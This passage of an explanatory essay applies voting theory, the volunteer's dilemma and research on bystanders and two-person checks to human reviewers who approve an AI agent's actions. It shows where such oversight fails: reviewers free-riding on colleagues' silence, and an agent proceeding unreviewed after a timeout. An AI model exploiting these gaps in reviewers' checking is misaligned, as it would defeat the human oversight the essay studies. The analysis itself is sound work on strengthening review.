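|---|---|---|---|
| One at 90%, two at 65% | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| One at 83%, two at 79% | 90% | 83% | 42% |
| Two at 83%, one at 79% | 91% | 83% | 32% |

When there was one clear expert, abstaining helped the group, and nearly all the less informed members abstained. But many also abstained when the expert's advantage was only four percentage points and their votes would have improved the decision. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. If both experts vote, the third member is mistaken to abstain, because when the experts disagree, the third vote replaces a coin toss with a hint that is right 79% of the time. When all three members had 79% hints, only 6% of choices were abstentions. Morton and Tyran conclude that people follow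 a norm of letting the experts decide, even where it makes the group worse off.

Evidence from real elections fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Feddersen and Pesendorfer cite an estimate that four more years of schooling raise the likelihood of voting by 4 to 13 percentage points. Better-informed people might vote more because they defer less, or because they expect more from their own choice. McMurray notes in a separate paper that earlier field research had barely tried to distinguish these explanations.

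### Do people reason from being pivotal?

Esponda and Vespa (2012) directly tested the reasoning behind the theory in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*. Each participant voted alongside two computers that followed known rules. A jar held ten balls, for example seven red and three blue, and the software drew one. The computers saw its colour, and both voted red if it was red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability, say one half, and otherwise voted red. The participant saw neither the ball nor the computers' votes, and earned $2 if the majority vote matched the ball's colour.

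The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. Voting blue is therefore best whatever the mix of balls, even though the seven red balls in this example make red look like the better vote. Here, voting blue wins 92.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for voting red. Participants did not have to guess what other people would do, and they could find the best vote without calculating any odds.

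Most people still failed to find the right strategy. Over 45 rounds, 60 people played without feedback, and 58 learned the colour, the votes and their payoff after every round. By round 40, 19% of those without feedback and 47% of those with it had settled on the right strategy. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), reports that 50% to 80% of people behaved non-optimally, depending on feedback. Most of those who did voted for the more common colour in the jar, for the colour that the computers were more likely to choose, or for some mixture of the two.

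Hints barely helped. As one hint, Esponda and Vespa asked participants how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed. Of the 76 people still voting incorrectly, half gave the right answer, but only one of the 76 then voted correctly in the next four rounds. A full written explanation worked better, raising the share of correct voters from 28% to 57% among people without feedback and from 52% to 62% among those with it.

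In another version, 58 new participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own. When asked how to vote if the computers disagreed, 78% gave the right answers. They later advised someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, and only 21% gave the right advice throughout. Most could draw the inference from votes they saw, but not from votes they had to imagine. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment on beliefs, in which people treated information as weaker evidence when they had to imagine receiving it.

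A participant who thinks "the others know more than I do" will abstain just as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict, without asking what would be true if their vote were decisive. Battaglini and colleagues' results therefore support the theory's prediction of who abstains, but they are weak evidence that people abstain for the reason it gives. The Copenhagen experiment makes it more plausible that people simply defer to those they think know more, since participants there also deferred when reasoning as if their vote were decisive would have led them to vote.

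Esponda and Vespa's test may be unusually hard, however, because participants could not abstain and the right vote often went against what they knew about the jar. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many people behaved as if they assumed their vote would decide the outcome in several variations of a jury game, although they largely failed to do so in another.

### Juries and the unanimity rule

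A voter can infer something different from being decisive when one person can block the outcome. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) examine how strategic jurors behave under a unanimity rule, where a jury convicts only if every juror votes guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is probably innocent can change the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. If the others are voting honestly, their votes are strong evidence of guilt, so the juror should distrust their own impression and vote guilty too.

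Suppose a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict, and the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror forms an independent impression that is right 80% of the time, and wants to convict only if at least 90% sure of guilt. If all of them voted honestly, they would convict an innocent defendant about four times in a billion. But a juror's vote matters only if the other eleven vote guilty, and eleven honest guilty votes should make even a juror with an impression of innocence almost certain of guilt, so honest voting is not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, jurors who think the defendant innocent vote guilty 58% of the time. This weakens each guilty vote as evidence, so that a doubting juror whose vote is decisive is exactly 90% sure of guilt. The jury then convicts about 0.7% of innocent defendants and acquits about 65% of guilty ones, compared with 0.5% and 61% for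 a jury of six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that requiring unanimity can make both kinds of error common, and that enlarging a jury can make it more likely to convict the innocent.

Real jurors can talk to one another, and if they cannot agree, the trial may end in a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and finds conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

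Esponda and Vespa discuss an earlier laboratory test in which participants did vote against their private information under unanimity but not under majority rule. They suggest that some people may have a simpler motive here too, and vote to convict because they don't want to be the one person who sets the defendant free.

### How much does a colleague's silence show?

A review team resembles a unanimous jury if any single flag stops an action. A flag then changes the outcome only if no one else raises one. A reviewer with a vague suspicion should therefore consider how likely an error is, assuming no one else has flagged the action.

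Suppose 5% of actions are faulty and two colleagues check every action. Each independently catches 80% of the faulty actions and never flags a sound one. Of 10,000 actions, 500 are faulty, and both colleagues miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 500 = 20 of them. They also leave the 9,500 sound actions unflagged. So when neither colleague flags an action, the chance that it is faulty is 20 in 9,520, or about 0.2%.

If each colleague instead checks only one action in ten, each catches 8% of errors. Both miss about 423 of the 500 faulty actions (0.92 × 0.92 × 500), so an action that neither flags has a 423 in 9,923 chance of being faulty. That is about 4.3%, compared with 5% if nobody had checked.

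In the last column of the table, the reviewer has also noticed something odd, such as an unfamiliar file name, that appears four times as often in faulty actions as in sound ones.

| How often each colleague checks | Chance of an error after their silence | The same, if the reviewer has noticed something odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Half the time | 1.9% | 7% |
| One time in ten | 4.3% | 15% |
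| Never | 5% | 17% |

If every error were a catastrophe, Turan's 2% threshold for stopping an action would apply. The odd file name would then justify a flag if colleagues checked half the time, but not if they always checked. So the right response to the same clue depends on how careful the colleagues are, which a reviewer usually cannot tell from their approvals.

The calculation also assumes that the colleagues' mistakes are independent. If both miss the same 20% of errors, perhaps because those errors are subtle, the chance of an error after their silence is about 1%, five times the figure in the first row. Their silence is also weaker evidence if they reason like strategic jurors. Each may notice something odd but say nothing, trusting the others to object if it matters. Three people could then approve a command that each would have stopped alone.

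A seller with a good product has every reason to reveal its quality, so a buyer should take silence as bad news. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (Piermont, 2021) cites an experiment in which buyers were not sceptical enough of sellers who disclosed nothing. It models such buyers as treating silence as no information. A reviewer who treated the silence of careful colleagues the same way would worry more than necessary. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and take silence as a sign that the action is safe when colleagues never looked. The experiment did not test that mistake, and nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers of AI actions make either one.

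### Guessing and looking

The swing voter's curse gives an uninformed reviewer a good reason not to guess. A reviewer who cannot read the language a command is written in can add little to the judgment of colleagues who can. If 5% of the AI's actions are wrong, a reviewer who flags at random would be stopping a sound action 95% of the time, and 99.8% of the time if two careful colleagues had already let the action through. This reviewer should abstain by passing the prompt to someone who can read it.

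People seem more willing to withhold a guess when the ballot has an explicit option for it. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro ran a pen-and-paper experiment in which some ballots included a "nil vote". As their model predicted, the option reduced uninformed voting, whether or not participation was compulsory. A prompt that offers only "approve" and "refuse" lacks such an option. An "I did not check this" button would add one, though the experiment tested ballots, not software.

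The curse does not justify skipping a command that the reviewer could read in half a minute. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, chance determines who is informed before the election, and the uninformed cannot become informed. The informed voters also never make mistakes, so another expert would add little. Human reviewers do miss errors. In the example with two careful colleagues, 20 faulty actions in 10,000 get past both. A third reviewer who checks and catches only 40% of those would stop eight more. Unlike an uninformed voter, this weaker reviewer cannot outvote a colleague who has found an error, because one flag is enough to stop the action. They can do harm only by raising false alarms.

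Großer and Seebauer (2016), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, let laboratory participants buy an imperfect hint about which of two options was better for the whole group. Many voted without buying it even when they were free to abstain, contrary to what the swing voter's curse predicts. The groups made poor decisions as a result. But *Voter motivation and the quality of democratic choice* reports a separate experiment in which participants were less ignorant than standard theory predicts. They also responded to the price of information, much as the maze-solvers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study responded to how hard an explanation was to check.

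An approval prompt requires an answer before work can continue, which makes it a little like compulsory voting. Rohde (2024), in *Can compulsory voting reduce information acquisition?*, shows in a model that a fine large enough to make everyone vote can reduce the number who become informed, if voting takes little effort. *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* similarly concludes that allowing abstention leads more people to inform themselves when doing so takes a lot of effort compared with voting. When uninformed people can abstain, fewer people vote, so an informed vote is more likely to decide the outcome and information is worth more.

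Approving an agent's command takes one click, but understanding it may take several minutes. These models therefore suggest that some reviewers would check more if others could decline to answer. Großer and Seebauer observed the opposite in groups of three and seven, where more people bought information when voting was compulsory.

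## What does game theory predict when several people can check the same action?

A volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit everyone, so each person hopes that someone else will make it. *Let George Do It* gives the example of a hazard that somebody ought to report. One call protects everyone, but if they all believe that someone else will call, nobody does. Diekmann (1985) introduced the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and pointed out that no choice is best whatever the others do, because volunteering is worthwhile only if nobody else does. Reviewers who can all see the same AI action are in a similar position if one flag is enough to stop it.

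For a reviewer working alone, the chance that no other safeguard would catch an error was a fixed number, s. When the other safeguards are colleagues, s depends on how often they check, which depends on how often they expect others to check.

### How often would each reviewer check?

Diekmann's volunteers always succeed, but reviewers miss some errors even when they check, so the game needs a small change. Suppose n reviewers see the same action and decide separately whether to check it. Each checks with probability x and loses L if an error gets through. The error rate q, detection rate d and cost c have the same meaning as before.

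- A colleague finds the error in a faulty action with probability dx, and so misses it with probability 1 − dx.
- All n − 1 colleagues miss it with probability (1 − dx)^(n−1).
- A check is therefore worth q × d × L × (1 − dx)^(n−1) to the person who makes it.

If this value were above c, each reviewer would prefer to check every time, and if it were below c, each would prefer never to check. Reviewers who check only some of the time must therefore find the two equal, which gives

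(1 − dx)^(n−1) = k, where k = c/(qdL)

Here k is the effort a check takes divided by the check's value to a reviewer working alone. Raising both sides to the power n/(n−1) gives k^(n/(n−1)), the chance that all n reviewers miss an error.

The formula applies when k lies between (1 − d)^(n−1) and 1. If k is above 1, a check isn't worth the effort even for a sole reviewer, so nobody checks. If k is below (1 − d)^(n−1), errors are so harmful that everyone checks every time, and the formula would give an x above 1.

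The table uses a detection rate of 90% and a k of 0.3. If the error rate is 1% and each check costs $1, these values imply that each reviewer loses about $370 when an error gets through.

| Reviewers | How often each checks | Average checks per action | Actions nobody checks | Errors missed | Errors missed if all always checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 1.56 | 5% | 9% | 1% |
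| 3 | 50% | 1.51 | 12% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.39 | 22% | 26% | almost none |

Ten reviewers make more checks in total than one does, but miss more than twice as many errors. Their checks fall at random, so some actions get two or three while more than a fifth get none. As the team grows further, the share of errors missed approaches k, or 30%.

A second reviewer reduces missed errors here only because k is low. Two reviewers miss k² of the errors and one misses 1 − d, so the second helps only if k is below √(1 − d), which is about 0.32 in this case. The programmer in the earlier example, whose $1 check was worth $1.20, has a k of 0.83 and a detection rate of 60%. This programmer misses 40% of errors when working alone. If a colleague with the same k and detection rate could also check, each would check only 28% of the time, and together they would miss 69% of errors.

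These results also depend on every reviewer bearing the full loss. If the team instead splits a single $370 loss equally, k doubles to 0.6 with two people, and they miss 36% of errors. With three people, k is 0.9 and they miss 85%. With four, nobody checks.

### Why naming a reviewer helps

The game also has equilibria in which one person always checks and the rest never do. The person who checks keeps doing so because nobody else would catch the error. The others don't start because a second check could catch only the 10% of errors that the first one missed, so it would be worth 33 cents to the person making it and cost $1. More generally, this arrangement is stable if k is between 1 − d and 1.

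A team of ten has ten such equilibria, one for each person who might do the checking, and nothing in the game indicates which to expect. If the team agrees on who will check, nobody gains by breaking the agreement. Diekmann similarly concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate freely.

For a team of ten, naming one reviewer reduces the share of missed errors from 26% to 10%. It also lowers each reviewer's expected cost, counting both checks and losses from errors. That cost is $1.11 per action when all ten check at random, and averages 47 cents when they take turns as the named reviewer. Diekmann noted that the random equilibrium is poor because its players can expect no more than they would get by volunteering every time.

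Naming a reviewer cannot make a check worthwhile to someone who would skip it when working alone, and it doesn't get two people to check. Two reviewers who always checked would miss only 1% of errors, and if an error costs the company $10,000, the second check is worth $9 to the company. But a second named reviewer who trusts the first would still gain only 33 cents from a check that takes $1 of effort, so they need some other reason to do it.

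### What if reviewers act in turn, or differ?

Suppose reviewers decide one after another and can see whether anyone before them checked. If nobody has, the last reviewer will check, since the action depends on that person alone. Everyone earlier can foresee this and skip. The team therefore makes one check and misses 10% of errors, as it would with a named reviewer. But if the software shows only that a colleague clicked "approve", the next reviewer cannot tell a check from a skip, and the result is almost the same as if everyone had decided at once.

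People can also wait to see if someone else will act. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer, and the round ended as soon as one came forward. About 84% of the groups found one, but around two-thirds of those did so only in the last moments. An AI agent that waits for an answer could lose a lot of time this way, and one that goes ahead after a time limit could sometimes run an action nobody has looked at.

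The order of decisions also affects who is responsible afterwards. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts a person as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have prevented it whatever the others did. In one example, fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Both factories are responsible because either could have saved the fish, and this would still be true if they decided in turn. Similarly, if any one refusal stops an action, every reviewer who approved it is responsible for the harm. But if stopping it takes two refusals and both reviewers approve, neither could have prevented the harm alone, so nobody is responsible under this definition. The definition leaves out what each person knew, which matters for a reviewer who had no reason to be suspicious.

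When reviewers differ in skill, the weaker one can end up checking more often. Suppose one reviewer finds 90% of errors and another finds 80%, with the same $1 cost and $370 loss. In the equilibrium where both check at random, the weaker reviewer checks 88% of the time and the stronger only 74%. The stronger reviewer gains more from each check, so they would check every time unless the colleague was already catching most errors. If the weaker reviewer finds only 60%, this equilibrium no longer exists. The stronger reviewer would check even if the colleague always did, so the colleague has no reason to check. A large enough gap in skill therefore leaves the checking to the better reviewer, even if nobody assigns it.

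A sense of duty lowers the effective cost of a check from c to c − D, where D is the value a reviewer places on doing their duty. If D is 50 cents for every reviewer, k falls from 0.3 to 0.15. A team of ten then misses 12% of errors instead of 26%, and a team of two misses about 2%. If only one of the ten feels a duty worth more than $1, that person always checks. Colleagues who know this never check, so the team misses 10% of errors, the same as if it had made that person responsible for checking.

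### What people do in experiments

Surprisingly, the theory predicts that a larger group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports a laboratory test of this prediction. Everyone received 1 unit of money if at least one person volunteered and 0.2 if no one did. Volunteering cost 0.2, so k was 0.25, close to the value in the table of reviewers.

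As predicted, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which contradicts the theory. Goeree and colleagues explain this with quantal response equilibrium, the model of imperfect choice that Levine and Palfrey used for voters. *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* fits that model to the same data and gets nearly identical estimates. The table compares the fitted rates with those predicted by the standard equilibrium.

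| Group size | Each volunteers, in theory | Each volunteers, fitted | Nobody volunteers, in theory | Nobody volunteers, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Random errors add volunteers in large groups, just as they add voters in large electorates. Participants also differed more than this simple model predicts. To account for that, Goeree and colleagues tried adding two things to the model: a "warm glow" from volunteering, much like D in the calculus of voting, and a dislike of volunteering when somebody else does too.

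These results may be too optimistic for large review teams. In the laboratory, a careless participant could as easily volunteer as hold back. But a reviewer who carelessly clicks through a prompt has skipped the check, so carelessness would reduce checking in teams of any size. Nobody appears to have tested the game with prompts that people can click through without checking, or with volunteers who sometimes fail.

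Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game only once, so they had no chance to learn. Each could volunteer to pay a fee, €5 in one version and €8 in another, that secured €10 for everyone in their group. At €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three (theory predicts about 29%), 20% in groups of fifteen (about 5%) and 21% in a group of 103 (less than 1%). Every group of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer, although there were only two groups of 39 and two of around 100. A third of the three-person groups had no volunteer when the fee was €5, and 59% had none when it was €8. Most teams reviewing an AI agent's work are probably closer in size to the three-person groups than to the larger ones.

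An experiment with real work found no effect of group size on volunteering. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired over 2,000 people through an online job platform to rate user comments for sentiment and hate speech. After the first 30 comments, each worker could volunteer to rate 30 more. If anyone on the team volunteered, everyone on it received a €0.90 bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The workers responded to incentives, since 68% continued when their bonus depended only on their own work, compared with 27% when there was no bonus.

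The workers didn't know exactly how long the task took each of their teammates. In that case, theory predicts that those who find the work easiest will volunteer, which is more intuitive than its prediction when skills are known. Workers who found the task less tiring and more interesting were indeed more likely to continue, but how long they had taken in the first round made no difference.

Like the students in Duffy and Tavits's voting experiment, these workers overestimated how much their own choice mattered. On average, those in teams of 300 put the chance that someone else would volunteer at 71%, when it was practically certain. Workers who thought others were likely to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what game theory predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people followed what they took to be the norm, or didn't want to seem lazy. But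 the study did not vary these beliefs experimentally, so something else could explain both the beliefs and the volunteering.

In a follow-up, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some workers that nobody would use their extra ratings. Volunteering among them fell from 72% in teams of 3 to 55% in teams of 30. When the ratings had a scientific use, volunteering fell from 73% to 64%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that a sense of purpose makes people think less strategically. But with only about 85 people in each condition, drops of 17 and 9 percentage points are too similar to show that purpose made the difference.

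Rating comments is more like reviewing an AI agent's actions than paying euros into a pool is, so these results give some reason to doubt that people check less just because their team is large. But the workers made only one such decision, whereas reviewers may face hundreds and get used to relying on one another.

### Committees that must pay for information

Free riding can also affect a committee that decides by majority vote. The economist Kaushik Mukhopadhaya modelled jurors who must each decide whether to make the effort of following a trial. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, restate the model with an example. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a juror who pays attention forms an opinion that is right 75% of the time. A correct verdict is worth 1 to every juror, and paying attention costs 0.1. Inattentive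 jurors abstain, and a coin toss settles ties. Their formulas give these results for the equilibrium in which all jurors behave alike:

| Jurors | How often each pays attention | Verdict is right | Verdict is right if all pay attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 3 | 42% | 71% | 84% |
| 12 | 10% | 69% | 97% |

Twelve jurors do slightly worse than one, although they would do far better if they all listened. In this model, a second attentive juror does not make the verdict more accurate. If the two agree, the verdict is the same as with one, and if they disagree, a coin toss is as good as either opinion. In the review game, by contrast, a second careful reader cuts the share of missed errors from 10% to 1%, because one reader's flag is enough.

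Mukhopadhaya himself assumed that the verdict is worth nothing if no juror listens. Under that assumption, jurors listen more, and a jury of three is the most accurate. Bag and colleagues also find equilibria in which some jurors never listen and the rest behave like a smaller jury, so extra jurors do no harm. But if the effort of listening is subtracted from the benefit of a correct verdict, a single juror is best under either assumption.

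Small committees also do better in other models. Gerardi and Yariv (2004), in *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, find that the best committee is limited in size even when its members can share what they learn. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, allow payments to members and still conclude that the committee most likely to choose correctly must be small.

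The voting rule also affects whether people gather information. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) shows that requiring unanimity to change the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. Otherwise the other members seldom all favour the change, so one member's vote rarely affects the outcome and that member has little reason to gather information. Letting any single reviewer stop an action amounts to requiring unanimity to approve it, so the result suggests this may be a poor rule when reviewers often misjudge sound commands.

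In Oliveros (2012), *Abstention, ideology and information acquisition*, voters choose how much to learn and can abstain. Those firmly committed to one side learn nothing and vote for it, while those who lean neither way and care little learn nothing and abstain. Some voters with a mild preference gather information, then vote for their side if the information supports it and abstain if it contradicts it. A reviewer inclined to trust an AI agent might similarly notice something odd and pass the action to a colleague instead of flagging it.

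Large groups can still decide well if a little information takes almost no effort to get. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) models voters who choose how accurate to be. A voter who makes no effort is right half the time, and raising that probability by x takes effort that increases with x. As the electorate grows, each voter learns less. Whether the majority is still likely to be right depends on how fast the required effort rises as x increases from zero.

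If the effort required is x³, small improvements take very little effort. Going from 101 voters to 1,001 lowers each voter's chance of being right from 58.2% to 53.2%, but it also lowers the majority's chance of being wrong from 4.7% to 2.0%. The majority does better because the average voter's advantage over a coin toss falls from 8.2 percentage points to 3.2, while the random variation in the vote share falls faster, from about 5 points to 1.6. If the effort is x², the two fall at the same rate, and the majority is wrong about 26% of the time with either number of voters. If even the smallest improvement takes significant effort for its size, voters in a large enough electorate learn nothing and the result is no better than a coin toss.

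In Großer and Seebauer's laboratory committees, many people voted without buying a hint. The committees were too small to show whether many small efforts add up to a good group decision.

Brief glances from many reviewers may not add up in the same way, for two reasons. First, Martinelli argues that people pick up some political information in everyday life, so acquiring the first bit of knowledge takes almost no effort. A reviewer may need a minute to learn what the AI agent was trying to do before they can make sense of a command. Second, majority voting averages out individual mistakes, but false alarms accumulate when any single flag can stop an action. If ten reviewers each glance at an action and independently flag 5% of sound actions, together they stop about 40% of them. Requiring several flags would reduce the false alarms, but then a reviewer who had read the command carefully and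 found a real error could not stop it alone.

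## Do people check less when others are also checking?

In a volunteer's dilemma with two reviewers, each may check only 78% of the time, even if either would always check alone. Psychologists have looked for this kind of drop since the 1960s, first among witnesses to emergencies and later among people who double-check machines, images and medicines. Nobody appears to have looked for it among people who review AI agents' actions.

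### Witnesses to an emergency

The bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to help when other people are present. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, and others believed that one or four unseen people could hear it too. Those who thought others were listening took longer to report it. According to *Bystander Apathy*, an introductory text, 85% of those who believed they were the only listener responded, compared with 31% of those who believed four other people were listening.

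The victim, however, needs only one person to respond. If five people each independently have a 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one does is 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. The experiment could not test this, because the other listeners did not exist. But the calculation shows that each person can be much less likely to respond in a group while the victim remains almost as likely to get help.

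Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, a modest effect. The effect was weaker among people who were not strangers, when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors who had agreed to do nothing, and in dangerous situations, which people recognise faster as emergencies. Among reviewers, the effect may be stronger because a faulty command rarely looks like an emergency, or weaker because team members usually know one another.

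Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, used surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town to study whether anyone helps in street fights and quarrels. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts. On average, about 16 people were present and nearly four of them intervened. Each additional bystander was associated with about 10% higher odds that somebody would help. A PsyPost news report, *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*, notes that the researchers counted even a calming touch as help, that the cameras covered nightlife areas where some bystanders had probably been drinking, and that a study of this kind cannot show that the extra bystanders caused the extra help.

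People who look for hidden faults are a better comparison for reviewers than bystanders at a street fight, because a bystander can see that something is wrong, while a reviewer finds out only by checking.

### Monitoring a machine in pairs

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. In early demonstrations, people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. According to the research reviewed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), loafing is strongest when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when two people's contributions duplicate each other. All three conditions can easily hold when two people check the same action.

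Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for loafing in a simulated chemical plant control room. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, did two tasks while an automatic system reported on one reaction chamber after another. They could also check each report by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same reports, and the researchers told them that only the team's performance would count. Over 48 minutes, the system made 144 reports, all correct.

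People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average. People with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap widened during the session because people working alone began to check slightly more and people with a partner slightly less. If a report counts as checked when either partner checked it, pairs checked 125. This was not significantly more than the 112 for one person alone, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

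Because the system never failed, that experiment measured only how many checks people made. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured how many failures people found. People who expected the researchers to judge only their team's performance made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Two partners together did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, the loss disappeared and pairs did better than one person. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people with a partner made fewer checks, and that the drop was smaller when they expected feedback.

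The chance of being pivotal does not easily explain the effect of feedback. A partner who also expects feedback will check more, so each person's check is less likely to catch a failure the other missed. Someone who cared only about failures slipping through would therefore have less reason to check. Feedback more likely gave people a private reason to find failures, whatever their partner did, much like the duty term D in the calculus of voting.

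Two people can still find more failures than one, even if each finds a quarter fewer than they would alone. Suppose a person working alone finds 40% of failures, and each of two partners finds 30%. If their misses are independent, together they find 51%. With the same one-quarter drop, the pair does better than one person unless someone working alone would find about 89% of failures or more.

Even so, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found little evidence for two-person checks when they reviewed research outside healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. The nine studies they found covered aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, and most were of fair quality. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of these studies.

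### Inspecting what someone else has already inspected

In the control room, partners worked at the same time, but reviewers often work one after the other, and the second may see what the first found.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people inspect images of circuit boards on a screen after a robot arm appeared to photograph the boards and mark their defects. The images were blurred except in a small window that the person moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people looked at and for how long. The researchers had scripted the robot's marks to show all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session but leave out five of the 24 in the last quarter.

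The analysis covered 42 students. Those who followed the robot found 3.3 of the five unmarked defects on average, compared with 4.2 for those who inspected the boards alone. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered around 90% of it, and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked at the boards without properly taking in what they saw. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak, since it appears to be statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which tests only whether people who followed the robot found fewer defects.

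This experiment resembles reviewing an AI agent's actions after an automatic checker has approved them. Loafing may explain the result, but so may the rarity of defects left to find. People who followed the robot went 240 images without coming across a defect it had missed, while people working alone had new defects to find throughout. Inspectors tend to miss rare targets even without a partner. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that the time a reviewer spends looking at a command is a poor measure of how well they check it.

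In Cymek's 2024 experiments, the partner was supposedly another person. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden among visual noise and similar-looking Fs. Only one image in ten contained a target. In the first experiment, the second inspector did not see what the first had marked, which is called blind review. The session had four parts with nine targets in each. On average, people working alone found 3.58 of the nine, first inspectors found 4.47 and second inspectors found 4.10, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs together found 6.38, but they spent almost twice as long on each image in total and averaged 3.0 false alarms per session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

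In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made. A script correctly marked every target in the first three parts and none in the last. The table shows how the groups behaved.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on each image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Targets found in the last part, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
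| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks. But second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone in time spent or targets found, so the shorter time is not clear evidence of loafing. Pairs found 6.06 of the last nine targets, again far more than one person did.

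These pairs existed only in the analysis, because the computers were not connected. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. Second inspectors, however, saw the marks of a partner who seemed perfect until the last part, and they might have searched harder with a more fallible one. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

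Having other work to do may also encourage loafing. In two earlier experiments by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less than people working alone, but those who didn't see the ratings showed no loafing. Cymek suggests that the extra workload explains why the drop was larger than in the letter search, though the experiments also differed in other ways. If workload does matter, a programmer who answers approval prompts while doing other work may be more likely to rely on a colleague's approval than someone who only reviews.

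### Double-checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study that Westbrook's team published in 2021. Observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses independently. Nurses completed over 93% of the required double-checks, but only 1% were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug.

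The required double-checks had no measurable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when the required double-check was completed and 71 per 100 when it was not, where an error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Only 231 doses were in the second group, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the results were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

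Optional double-checks looked more useful. Nurses chose to make them for about a quarter of the doses that did not require one. They made 29 errors per 100 of those doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the other doses that did not require a check. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a second check. Perhaps nurses asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion helps most. But the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways, so the checks may not have caused the lower error rate.

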